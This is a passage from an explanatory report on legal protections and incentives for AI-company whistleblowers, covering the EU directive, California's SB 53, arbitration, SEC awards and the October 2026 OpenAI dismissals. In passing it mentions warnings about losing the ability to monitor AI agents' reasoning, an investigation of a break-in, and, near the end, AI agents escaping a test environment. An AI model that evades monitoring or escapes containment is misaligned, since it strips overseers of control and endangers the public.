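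The directive has no separate category for dangers that break no rule, although it treats conduct that defeats the purpose of EU rules as a breach. This gap matters less than it would in California because the AI Act imposes substantive duties. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, must evaluate those models and mitigate their systemic risks, whatever the providers' published policies promise. An employee who reports that her company skipped the biological test is therefore likely to be reporting a breach even if the company never promised to run it.

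Under the EU's whistleblower directive, an employee may report inside the company, to a national authority or to an EU body. Reports about general-purpose models go to the European Commission's AI Office, which opened an online whistleblower tool in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a model provider can use the tool anonymously, in any official EU language, and can receive follow-up questions and progress updates through it. The directive also protects disclosure to the public when the authorities have failed to act within the time allowed, usually three months, or when there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest.

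The directive requires the authorities that member states designate to follow up reports diligently and normally give feedback within three months. California imposes no such duty on its attorney general. But the directive's duty does not cover the Commission, which alone enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The AI Office's follow-up on a report about a frontier model is therefore closer to a promise than a legal obligation.

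The directive's burden of proof favours the employee more than California's contributing-factor test does. Once she shows that she made a protected report and suffered a detriment, the court must presume that the report caused the detriment, and the employer has to prove that it acted on duly justified grounds. The engineer would therefore not need evidence of suspicious timing or of a change in her manager's manner. Member states must provide full compensation and make interim relief available until the case ends, though national law sets the test for granting interim relief. No employment contract or arbitration agreement can waive these rights. A whistleblower who had reasonable grounds to think her disclosure necessary is not liable for breaching confidentiality, or for how she obtained the information unless that was itself a crime.

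The EU goes furthest in letting others sue. The AI Act amended the Representative Actions Directive of 2020 so that consumer organisations can enforce the Act. A qualified organisation can ask a court to stop an infringement that harms, or may harm, consumers' collective interests, without showing that anyone has lost money. This is much closer to a citizen suit than anything in the American laws. A false claim to have tested a consumer chatbot would fit this procedure fairly well. A skipped weapons test would be a harder case, because the people at risk are the public at large and not specifically consumers, and the developer would argue that only the Commission may enforce the rules on general-purpose models. No court has decided these questions.

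Most frontier developers' safety staff work in the United States. An engineer in San Francisco can use the AI Office's tool, but if her American employer dismisses her for using it, she may be unable to sue in a European court. Section 1107.1 would not protect her report either, because the AI Office is not a "federal authority".

| Law | Who is protected | Reports of a danger that breaks no law | Employee's own suit | Who else may sue over the safety breach |
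|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Covered employees; other employees for breaches of law | Covered employees only, above the catastrophic threshold | Yes | Attorney general; others only if they lost money |
| Illinois | Any employee; some contractors | Yes, with no threshold | Yes, under the Whistleblower Act | Attorney general |
| Connecticut | Covered employees for catastrophic danger; any employee for breaches of law | Yes, but probably only the attorney general can enforce it | For breaches reported to a public body | Section 2 sets no safety duty |
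| New York | Any employee; individual contractors | Yes, with no threshold | Yes, under the Labor Law | Attorney general |
| Federal bill | Employees and contractors, current and former | Yes, if the company fails to respond | Yes, after 180 days | Bill sets no safety duty |
| EU | Anyone who learned of the breach through work | Only if the conduct defeats the purpose of EU rules | Yes, in national courts | Commission; possibly consumer organisations |

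### What federal pre-emption would leave

The federal government may displace some of the state laws. President Trump's Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 called for measures, including possible lawsuits against states, to check what it called "the most onerous and excessive" state AI laws, as Davis Polk notes. An order cannot repeal a state statute, so the threat depends on the courts and Congress. The order also asked for a legislative proposal and listed subjects the proposal should leave to the states. The list includes child safety and states' own purchases of AI, but not protection for employees. The White House's March 2026 recommendations would let states keep enforcing generally applicable laws against AI companies, but they contain no specific exception for whistleblower rules.

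If Congress followed those recommendations, the general statutes would probably survive because they are not limited to AI developers. Section 1107.1, section 20 of the Illinois act and Connecticut's section 2 would be at risk because they apply only to frontier developers. Their defenders could reasonably argue that they regulate employment, not model development, but a broadly worded federal clause on state laws "relating to" AI could defeat that argument.

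Californian employees would lose more than others. Without section 1107.1, nobody in the state would have a statutory claim for reporting a catastrophic danger that broke no law. If the transparency chapter were also lost, a company that skipped a test in its own framework would no longer be breaking state law, and an employee who reported it would need to identify some other violation to be protected. Section 1102.5 covers federal law, so the employee would regain protection if Congress replaced California's duty with a binding federal one. Employees in Illinois and New York would still be protected for reporting the danger itself.

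The federal whistleblower bill has no clause displacing state law, so an employee could use both. If Congress passed a pre-emption law without the whistleblower bill, or without an exception for employees, her remaining protection would depend on the state where she worked.

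## Whether employees will report and sue

A retaliation suit requires an employee to report a problem and then, if the company punishes her, to sue. The Californian engineer who knows about the skipped biological-weapon test would decide whether to report it while she still has a job and stock to lose.

### What an employee puts at risk

Her largest loss would probably be stock. If she is dismissed, she loses the $600,000 that has not yet vested, even without a special clause. Stock she already owns may be hard to sell, because private company shares are sold mainly in sales that the company arranges. OpenAI and Anthropic both planned to go public within a year, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), a New York Times article from September. A listing would make the shares much easier to sell, so an employee with doubts now has a strong reason to wait before reporting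 them.

She would also be looking for work among very few employers. California makes most non-compete clauses void, so she could join a rival, but managers at different companies can still talk to each other. AIWI, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers in AI, followed six people who had raised concerns under their own names. Three later founded organisations that work on AI accountability, and one still works for the company concerned. Another won a legal case but cannot find work. Six well-known people are too few to estimate a rate, but the last case shows that winning in court may not restore a career.

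Workers on H-1B visas, which many foreign engineers hold, also face a deadline. They generally have 60 days after their job ends to find a new sponsor, change their immigration status or leave the country. In the earlier example, a judge restored the engineer's job 44 days after her dismissal. If the judge had taken three weeks longer, an engineer on an H-1B visa would have passed the 60-day limit.

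The company may also accuse her of taking documents. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It does not clearly cover someone who copies files to her own laptop first, and it does not cover a report of a danger that involves no suspected violation. An employee who tells the attorney general which test logs exist runs much less risk than one who brings copies.

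### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him orally that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, and gave him no details and nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its AI agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations.

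OpenAI denies that the dismissals were related to safety concerns. Its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, attributes them to violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and refers to an unspecified breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. The three deny leaking to the press and say they discussed their outside contacts with board members and senior executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, a podcast commentary, Wiblin finds it suspicious that the company gave each of them a different reason in simultaneous meetings. He also cites later Wall Street Journal reporting that traces the firings to a leak investigation, which would fit OpenAI's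 account better.

No court has tested either version, and the press reports do not mention a lawsuit. A suit under section 1107.1 would be weakened by METR's absence from the list of protected recipients. Korbak's talks with METR would not count as protected disclosures, even though they were part of his job. His internal warnings might count if they reached someone with authority over him and described a catastrophic danger. Shifting explanations from OpenAI would help him show that the warnings contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI could still defeat the claim by proving that it would have dismissed him over the sensitive information alone.

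In April 2024 OpenAI fired two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaks after an internal investigation, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said in an interview that the supposed leak was a safety planning document he had shared with three outside researchers for comment, and that he had earlier sent the board a memo about weak security. Employees at any developer can learn from these cases that a company can point to how they shared information, which safety researchers do constantly, instead of disputing their safety concerns.

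### Exit agreements and reporting policies since 2024

The best-known attempt to keep AI staff quiet became public in May 2024, when Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, expected to lose equity that he estimated made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the clause embarrassed him. Within days OpenAI told former employees that they would keep their equity and released most of them from the promise.

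On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo, Saunders and eleven other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower law was not enough because it focuses on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were unregulated. They asked companies to give up non-disparagement agreements about risk, set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent expert body, support open criticism, and not punish staff who went public after other channels had failed. SB 53 now meets part of the first two requests but not the last.

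In July 2024 insiders complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission about OpenAI's confidentiality terms, and that October the company published its policy on raising concerns. OpenAI was the first major AI company to do so, according to Transformer's December 2025 article *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* Transformer found that the policy offered few specific guarantees and noted that reports go through the legal team, which would also defend the company against the person reporting. When the article appeared, Anthropic was about to publish its own policy, and Meta and Alphabet had not answered questions about theirs. Another AI company, which Transformer's source would not name, had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for companies to publish such policies.

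Other developers disclosed less. xAI told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, that it had a policy but kept it private, and the Chinese developer Zhipu declined to answer (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Survey Responses 01*, 2025). In a later survey, some developers said that the staff who handle reports can investigate senior managers and hire outside experts without approval (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Whistleblowing policies*, 2025). These answers are self-reported. AIWI wrote in *Call on AI companies* that no major AI company published figures on how well its system worked, and that many of the insiders it interviewed did not know, understand or trust their employer's policy. The channels and notices that SB 53 requires should do more to improve awareness than trust.

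Some employment contracts also still contain gag clauses. In October 2026 two researchers who had resigned from Google DeepMind in Britain revealed contract terms that forbade them to criticise the company for life. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that a Google executive told staff the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. The company dropped that part from new contracts but left existing ones unchanged. British law already voids any such term so far as it would prevent a protected disclosure. One employee thought the clause was probably unenforceable but feared it would still intimidate colleagues.

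California's general whistleblower statute forbids employers to adopt policies that prevent whistleblowing, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections Comments* (2025) points out, and SB 53 adds its own ban on gagging contracts. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), whistleblower lawyers Alexis Ronickher and Isabel Rothberg interpret SB 53's ban as covering agreements that stop employees from speaking publicly. But the text invalidates a clause only to the extent that it would prevent a disclosure protected by section 1107.1, so a promise not to talk to newspapers can still bind an employee.

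### Forced arbitration

Many American employment contracts send disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Critics call this forced arbitration when an employer makes it a condition of the job. The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements on the same terms as other contracts. California passed a law in 2019 to stop employers from imposing arbitration, but in 2023 a federal appeals court held that the federal act overrode it.

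If the engineer's contract contains an arbitration clause and she sues in superior court anyway, the company can ask the judge to compel arbitration. The judge decides whether she agreed to the clause, whether it covers her claim, and whether its terms are so one-sided that ordinary contract law makes them unenforceable. If the clause applies and is enforceable, the judge halts the suit and an arbitrator hears her retaliation claim.

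An employee who must arbitrate keeps her rights on paper. In *Armendariz v. Foundation Health* (2000), the California Supreme Court set minimum conditions for arbitrating claims like hers, including a neutral arbitrator, adequate discovery, a written decision and the remedies a court could award. The employer must also pay the costs unique to arbitration. The contributing-factor test and the fee rule of section 1107.1 would still apply.

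The public loses more from arbitration than she does. If she filed in court first, her complaint stays on the public file, but the testimony and test logs are not added to it. An arbitrator's award also does not settle the law for anyone else, and courts rarely overturn one for a legal mistake. Nobody yet knows how many security engineers are covered employees, or whether section 1107.1 itself allows damages, and private awards would leave both questions open.

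California requires arbitration providers to publish basic data on employment cases, such as the employer's name, the outcome and the amount. Alexander Colvin, a labour relations scholar, used this data in a 2011 study of 3,945 American Arbitration Association cases. Employees won 21.4 per cent of the cases that reached an award, and the median award to a winner was $36,500. Both figures were lower than those other researchers had reported for court trials. This may be partly because arbitrators hear some weak claims that a judge would have dismissed before trial.

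The arbitration clause also affects the temporary order, the most urgent part of the engineer's case. California's arbitration statute lets a party ask a court for provisional relief while arbitration is pending, but only if the eventual award might otherwise be "rendered ineffectual." Section 1107.1 has no such condition. The company would argue that nothing is at risk because an arbitrator can award her lost pay later. She would answer that back pay cannot restore a visa, or her place on a safety team before the next model's release. No court appears to have decided which standard governs an SB 53 claim, and a judge who applied the arbitration standard could remove much of what makes section 1107.1 unusual.

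The Labor Commissioner could choose to investigate the engineer's dismissal and sue over it in open court despite the arbitration clause. In a 2023 case about Uber and Lyft drivers, a California appeal court held that arbitration agreements between companies and workers do not bind public officials, who never signed them.

Companies seldom publish their employment contracts, so it is hard to tell how many AI employees have signed such clauses. Google announced in 2019, after employee protests, that it would stop requiring its staff to arbitrate disputes. Transformer reports that Meta invoked an arbitration clause in the contract of Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former public policy director at Facebook, to stop her from promoting a critical memoir she had published. On stage in London in late 2025, she gestured to her fellow speaker to answer whenever the conversation came near Facebook. Devin Kim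 sued xAI in open court, but a company can still ask a judge to compel arbitration after a suit begins.

### How often employees win, and how many keep quiet

SB 53 is too new to have a record, so the best evidence comes from older laws. No general federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, but Congress has passed laws protecting them in particular fields. One of these laws, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, covers employees of public companies who report fraud and uses almost the same burden of proof as section 1107.1. Lawyers expected it to favour employees.

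Richard Moberly's *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007) tested that expectation against more than 700 decisions from the act's first three years. Employees won 3.6 per cent of the cases that the Labor Department's investigators decided, and 6.5 per cent of those that went on to an administrative judge. Moberly found that officials read the act's coverage narrowly and sometimes misapplied the burden of proof. Many complaints therefore failed on a legal condition, such as who counted as a protected employee, before anyone weighed the company's motive. SB 53 has many such conditions. In the department's later yearly figures, findings for the employee are still rare and settlements are many times more common. Counting settlements, employees do better than Moberly's percentages suggest, though a settlement usually leaves no public finding.

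There is also good evidence that employees report more when retaliation would cost them less. *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) compared workplace safety complaints before and after American states changed their unemployment benefits, and found that employees filed more complaints with the safety regulator when benefits rose. This is a fairly clean test because unemployment benefits make dismissal less painful without affecting whether a workplace is dangerous. However, the study covers a different workforce, and a few hundred dollars a week matters far less to an engineer with $600,000 of unvested stock than to a warehouse worker.

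Surveys of AI staff provide weaker evidence. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency survey in which 82 per cent of AI workers said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting because raising a concern felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42 per cent cited fear of an industry blacklist and 40 per cent fear of losing equity. The question covered concerns about capability and accuracy as well as safety, so the 82 per cent probably includes many people who only doubted a product claim. AI workers are also a much wider group than the staff of frontier developers.

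In a better survey now under way, AIWI and Coventry University have been anonymously asking employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta what stops them from speaking up. They have promised a report, but no results appear to be public yet. Interview research at the University of Manchester is consistent with the Movchan figures. It describes engineers who recognise ethical risks but find that workplace culture keeps them from acting. The university's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* announces a larger survey to test this.

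Staff who do speak up often go to journalists, which the law does not protect. AIWI counted sixteen cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders anonymously raised AI safety concerns this way.

### What a suit is worth to the engineer

In the earlier example without a temporary order, the engineer lost $850,000, counting salary, stock and distress, and would receive $860,000 if she won. Suppose she has a 30 per cent chance of winning, which is higher than Moberly's and Colvin's rates, partly to allow for settlements. Suppose also that the award comes after two years, that she discounts future money at 10 per cent a year, and that the court makes the company pay her lawyers in full if she wins. On the day of her dismissal, the suit is worth 0.30 × $860,000 ÷ 1.21, or about $213,000, which is a quarter of her loss.

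The table changes one assumption at a time. It does not discount her losses, which build up over two years, so it slightly overstates the shortfall.

| Assumption changed | Her loss | Value of the suit | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $850,000 | $213,000 | $637,000 |
| 10 per cent chance of winning | $850,000 | $71,000 | $779,000 |
| 50 per cent chance of winning | $850,000 | $355,000 | $495,000 |
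| Judgment after four years | $850,000 | $176,000 | $674,000 |
| $3 million of unvested stock | $3,250,000 | $808,000 | $2,442,000 |
| Judge grants the temporary order | $175,000 | $46,000 | $129,000 |

For an engineer on this pay, the temporary order matters most. It reduces her shortfall by about $508,000, while raising her chance of winning from 30 to 50 per cent reduces it by $142,000. Delay has the smallest financial effect. Even a certain victory would not fully compensate her, because $860,000 after two years is worth about $711,000 to her at the start. Punitive damages could change that, but she could not count on them.

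Having more unvested stock makes an engineer more likely to sue if she is dismissed, but less likely to risk dismissal by reporting. An engineer with $3 million of unvested stock has a suit worth almost four times as much as the first engineer's, but her shortfall is also almost four times as large. If each thought there was a one-in-five chance that the company would dismiss her for reporting, the expected cost of reporting would be about $127,000 for the first engineer and $488,000 for the second. The senior researchers who best understand a model's dangers are likely to be in the second engineer's position.

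The reasoning above assumes that an engineer will report only if it pays, which may not be true. Ronickher and Rothberg argue that few workers can afford to lose their livelihood for the public good, but safety researchers at frontier developers aren't typical workers.

### The case that AI staff will speak anyway

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Others spoke out without resigning. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Julie Steele of OpenAI said that AI companies needed to slow down. The Irish Times reported that employees at several laboratories were urging executives to pause development. A new group called the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff offered to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments.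 Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee who announced the group, encouraged those who stayed to consider how to use their leverage.

Employees have leverage because their skills are scarce. Wiblin argues that pressure from staff works because companies fear that employees will come to see them as the bad guys, making it harder to keep and hire talent. Acting in large numbers also helps. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Wang, who wrote that she and 1,385 others had signed a petition asking the American government to pace AI development. She guessed that this was 8 to 10 per cent of all employees at frontier laboratories. No company could easily fire that many people, so each signatory risks much less than a lone whistleblower.

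This is good evidence that many AI employees will express alarm, and the Movchan survey does not show that they are all too frightened to talk. It is weaker evidence that they will report a specific breach. Signing a petition about the pace of AI reveals nothing confidential, but the engineer would have to tell an official that a named test at her company never took place. Wang lost her job within months of signing, though OpenAI denies any link to her views.

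The qualities that encourage reporting also make suits less likely. An engineer who joins a rival within a month of being fired has small losses to claim, and someone who resigns in protest has usually suffered no retaliation to sue over. Coxon would have had no case under section 1107.1 unless Anthropic had forced him out.

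## The SEC model: paid tips and protected employees

In the earlier example, the dismissed engineer's suit was worth about a quarter of what she had lost. An employee who exposes securities fraud may also be paid by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets. Congress set up the SEC's programme for paying informants in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The Senate committee that worked on the act wrote that whistleblowers risk "career suicide" (Wang, 2026, *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*). Employees who report securities violations can also bring one of two federal retaliation suits, so securities law offers both a reward and protection from retaliation, while SB 53 offers only the protection.

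### From tip to award

An informant sends the SEC a tip about a possible violation of securities law. She can stay anonymous if a lawyer files the tip for her, though she must identify herself to the SEC before it pays her. SEC staff decide whether to investigate, and the commissioners decide whether to bring a case. If the case ends in sanctions of more than $1 million, the SEC posts a notice and she has 90 days to claim an award. The SEC must pay successful claimants between 10 and 30 per cent of what it collects, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The money comes from a fund, financed by past violators, that held about $319 million in September 2025.

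The SEC decides whether to sue and on what terms to settle. The informant cannot object to a weak settlement or pursue the case herself if the agency drops it. She can appeal to a court if the SEC denies her an award, but not over the size of an award within the 10 to 30 per cent range. She is also paid only if the SEC collects money. In one 2025 order, the SEC credited an informant with identifying key witnesses and documents and saving its staff significant time, but paid no award because it had not collected any money.

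Her tip must also be original, voluntary and useful to the case. A tip is not voluntary if an investigator has already asked her about the subject, so anyone who goes to a newspaper first risks being disqualified. A claimant called Doe in court papers failed this test, and complained that the SEC was withholding a reward because he had spoken to the press. The appeals court, whose ruling is reproduced in the Supreme Court filing *Exhibits to Doe Application for Extension to File Cert* (2026), rejected that complaint and accepted the SEC's reading of "voluntarily". But it held that the SEC had abused its discretion by refusing him an exemption and giving only a perfunctory restatement of the law's aims as its reason.

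The SEC's rules also exclude most information from employees whose main duties are compliance or internal audit, unless, for example, they reported it inside the company and then waited 120 days. An AI developer could argue that an engineer who checks whether models meet the company's framework does compliance work. She could reply that she runs experiments on models and is not responsible for the company's legal compliance, but she would be safer reporting internally first. The rules encourage all employees to do this. One who goes to the SEC within 120 days of an internal report keeps the date of that report, and the SEC may increase her award percentage for having used the company's channel.

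### Awards in 2025 and 2026

The SEC's whistleblower awards fell from $255 million in fiscal year 2024, by Wang's count, to just over $60 million in fiscal year 2025. That year the SEC made awards to 48 people and denied claims from 275. It received about 27,000 tips, about 12,000 of them from two people.

The SEC then denied all 24 claims it decided in the last three months of 2025, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. Its first award since 30 September 2025 came on 26 February 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for February 2026* (2026). Jacobin's *Trump’s SEC Is Moving to Silence Investor Whistleblowers* (2026), a critical article in a left-wing magazine, reports that Paul Atkins, who became chairman in April 2025, has argued that the programme creates "perverse incentives". The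 article's claim that the administration had effectively silenced the programme was premature. By the end of September 2026 the SEC had awarded more than $158 million to 65 people and received about 26,000 tips over the year, according to Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026).

Much of that money came late in the year. By 10 August the SEC had awarded $88 million that year, nearly 90 per cent of it to three people. Fourteen people had received less than $500,000 each, too little to cover the engineer's $637,000 shortfall. Smoak (2026), in *SEC Continues Flood of Whistleblower Awards*, counts 14 award orders between 22 and 30 September. An employee deciding whether to report would have seen a string of refusals in January 2026 and a rush of payments in October, although Congress had not changed the law.

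Future awards depend on current enforcement, which is falling. The SEC brought 348 enforcement actions in fiscal year 2026, down from 456 the year before, and obtained orders for $1.095 billion, a historic low. Even if informants had prompted every case and received the full 30 per cent, they would have shared no more than $329 million. About 16 of the 235 stand-alone actions, fewer than 7 per cent, were against public companies or their subsidiaries. The agency also dropped its long-standing rule that a party who settles may not publicly deny the allegations. An AI company could therefore pay a penalty to settle a case over a safety statement and still publicly insist that the statement was true.

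### Two retaliation suits

Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies, and section 21F(h) of the Securities Exchange Act, which Dodd-Frank added, protects people who report to the SEC. Someone who meets the conditions of each can use both provisions.

| | Sarbanes-Oxley § 806 | Dodd-Frank § 21F(h) |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Listed companies, their subsidiaries and contractors | Any employer |
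| Who must receive the report | A federal agency, Congress or a superior | The SEC |
| First step | Complaint to the Labor Department within 180 days | Suit in federal court, usually within six years |
| Main remedies | Reinstatement, back pay, special damages, lawyers' fees | Reinstatement, double back pay, lawyers' fees |
| Forced arbitration | Void | Courts have generally enforced it |

Section 806 protects an employee who reasonably believes that she is reporting mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, or a breach of an SEC rule. She may sue in federal court, with a jury, if the Labor Department has not decided her complaint within 180 days. If the department's investigators find reasonable cause to believe the company retaliated, they can order it to reinstate her while it contests the finding. Federal judges have disagreed about whether courts can enforce these reinstatement orders, which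 resemble the temporary order in SB 53.

The ban on forced arbitration is a larger advantage over California law. An arbitration clause signed before the dispute cannot keep a section 806 claim out of court, so evidence about a false statement may enter the public record. Dodd-Frank created this ban for Sarbanes-Oxley suits but did not extend it to suits under its own SEC whistleblower provision.

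In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three that section 806 protects employees of a public company's private contractors as well as the company's own employees. Jackie Lawson and Jonathan Zang worked for private companies that managed and advised Fidelity's mutual funds. The funds were public companies but, like most mutual funds, had no employees. Both said their employers had punished them for raising concerns about the funds. Lower courts have since tended to require a connection between the reported fraud and the contractor's work for the public company. Someone who tests models under contract for a public AI developer, and reports that the developer misdescribed her results to investors, would have a good claim under section 806 but none under SB 53.

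Dodd-Frank covers private employers too, but the Supreme Court read it narrowly in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018). Paul Somers, a vice president at a property company, told senior managers about suspected securities violations. The company dismissed him before he had reported anything to the SEC, so all nine justices agreed that he was not a "whistleblower" under Dodd-Frank's definition. An employee who tells only her manager therefore cannot sue under Dodd-Frank. The ruling gives employees a reason to report to the SEC when they report to their managers, and the law firm Crowell & Moring thought it partly explained that year's rise in tips (*SEC Whistleblower Office Reports Record Numbers for FY2018*, 2018).

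*Murray v. UBS* shows how long such a suit can take. Trevor Murray researched commercial mortgage-backed securities for UBS's clients, and SEC rules required him to certify that his reports reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that the trading desk was pressing him to slant them, and UBS dismissed him in 2012. A jury awarded him about $900,000 in 2017. An appeals court set the verdict aside because the judge had not told the jury that Murray had to prove retaliatory intent, but in February 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously held that he did not have to. In February 2025, 13 years after his dismissal, the appeals court set the verdict aside again and ordered a new trial. Two of the three judges objected that the jury instructions had let Murray win if his whistleblowing merely "tended to affect" his dismissal "in any way".

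The second ruling could matter in California, because an AI company sued under section 1107.1 will want a similarly strict instruction. The employee would cite the California Supreme Court's reading in *Lawson v. PPG*, which is more favorable to employees. Federal decisions on Sarbanes-Oxley do not bind California courts on a state statute.

### Gag clauses and the complaint about OpenAI

SEC Rule 21F-17(a) forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation. It covers confidentiality agreements, severance terms and employment contracts, and the SEC can enforce it without showing that the company did anything else wrong. Perkins Coie's *Whistleblower Protection Remains SEC Priority* describes settled charges against seven public companies in 2024. The rule also binds private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources,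 an energy company, $225,000 for making departing employees give up any whistleblower reward.

The first case of this kind under Atkins came in May 2026, according to Regulatory Oversight's *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (2026). Foot Locker had made severance pay conditional on the same sort of waiver. It paid $148,000, although it had never enforced the clause and had removed it before SEC staff contacted the company, as the law firm Troutman (2026) notes. The sum is small for a large retailer, but the SEC was able to act without showing that the clause had silenced an employee.

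Insiders at OpenAI relied on this rule in a July 2024 letter to Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chairman. They said OpenAI's agreements had required staff to waive whistleblower rewards and to get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. They also objected to non-disparagement terms that made no exception for the SEC. They asked the agency to review the company's contracts and fine it for each improper agreement. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. The SEC has not announced any action on the complaint.

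The complaint is an instructive precedent because it did not depend on proving that a model was dangerous, or even that OpenAI had misled an investor. The rule applied even though OpenAI's shares were not listed. SB 53 also bans gagging contracts, but it gives the attorney general no penalty to seek against a company that writes one. The SEC's rule protects only communications about securities violations, so a contract that barred staff from warning a public-health agency about a biological risk would not breach it.

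### What researchers found about insiders

The best evidence that retaliation complaints change companies comes from accounting research. Jaron Wilde's *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting and Tax Aggressiveness* (2017) compares companies whose employees had filed retaliation complaints with the Labor Department under Sarbanes-Oxley with similar companies that faced no complaint. In the years after a complaint, the accused companies became less likely to misreport their finances and less aggressive in avoiding tax.

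This supports the claim that an employee's suit can benefit the public, because the complaints concerned the employees' own treatment and the companies' accounts still improved. But a company may attract a complaint when its conduct is at its worst and then improve for other reasons, such as a change of managers, and a comparison group only partly controls for this. Financial reporting also has outside auditors and detailed rules, so a finance director worried by a complaint knows what to correct. An AI company's safety framework may leave much more room for argument about what counts as a correction.

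In *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (2018), Andrew Call, Wilde and two other researchers examined cases that regulators brought over false financial statements. They found that when a whistleblower was involved, regulators began proceedings sooner, companies and employees faced higher penalties, and employees received longer prison sentences. The study was observational, so part of the difference may arise because insiders come forward about the worst frauds. The earlier proceedings are still encouraging for AI safety, where the attorney general may learn of a skipped test only from an insider.

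Neither study tests whether paying informants produces more or better tips, because most of their data predate the SEC's first award in 2012. *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* (Sadoudi, 2026) cites a 2024 report by the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, which concluded that rewards increase whistleblowing.

### When a safety breach misleads investors

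The SEC can act if a company deceives investors about biological-weapon tests, though it has no authority over the tests themselves. Federal law forbids false or misleading statements of material fact in connection with the purchase or sale of securities, and a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it important. The ban also covers private companies. In 2018 the SEC charged Theranos, which had never listed its shares, with raising more than $700 million by exaggerating what its blood-testing technology could do.

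If the engineer's company told investors in a funding round that it runs every test its framework requires before each release, the skipped test would make that statement false. The company would argue that no investor cares about a single test when the largest penalty for skipping it is $1 million and the company is worth hundreds of billions. The engineer's lawyer would answer that a model that helped someone make a weapon could lead to lawsuits, a forced withdrawal of the model and the loss of major customers. The SEC could make the lawyer's argument more easily if executives had presented safety as a reason to invest. A false transparency report that no investor relied on is a harder case, although the SEC can treat a public statement as misleading to the market when investors would be expected to read it.

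When the SEC does act on such statements, the awards can be large. In April 2026 it awarded more than $50 million for a tip that led to an investigation of misleading disclosures to investors, according to Legal 500's *SEC Whistleblower Awards Are Rebounding* (2026). That is more than fifty times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53. An employee of an AI company can already seek such an award if she can describe the breach as a deception of investors. SB 53 should protect the same tip as a report to a "federal authority" if it also describes a violation of the transparency chapter or a catastrophic danger.

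An employee's position would be stronger if her company went public. Section 806 already covers staff at Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft because those companies are listed. Announcing plans for a listing is not enough, so it would cover staff at OpenAI and Anthropic only once their company's shares are registered or a registration statement for a public offering takes effect. Section 806 also covers staff of subsidiaries whose results appear in a listed parent's consolidated accounts, so coverage of xAI's staff depends on the status of SpaceX, which took over xAI in early 2026.

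A listed company must also publish regular reports on its risks, which gives an employee more statements to check. For example, Google had found a flaw that exposed the personal data of users of its social network, Google+, but its parent company, Alphabet, said in its quarterly filings that its risk factors had not materially changed. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue over that omission, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. By the same reasoning, if a listed developer's agents had already escaped a test environment and the developer warned only that they "could" do so, it might mislead its investors.

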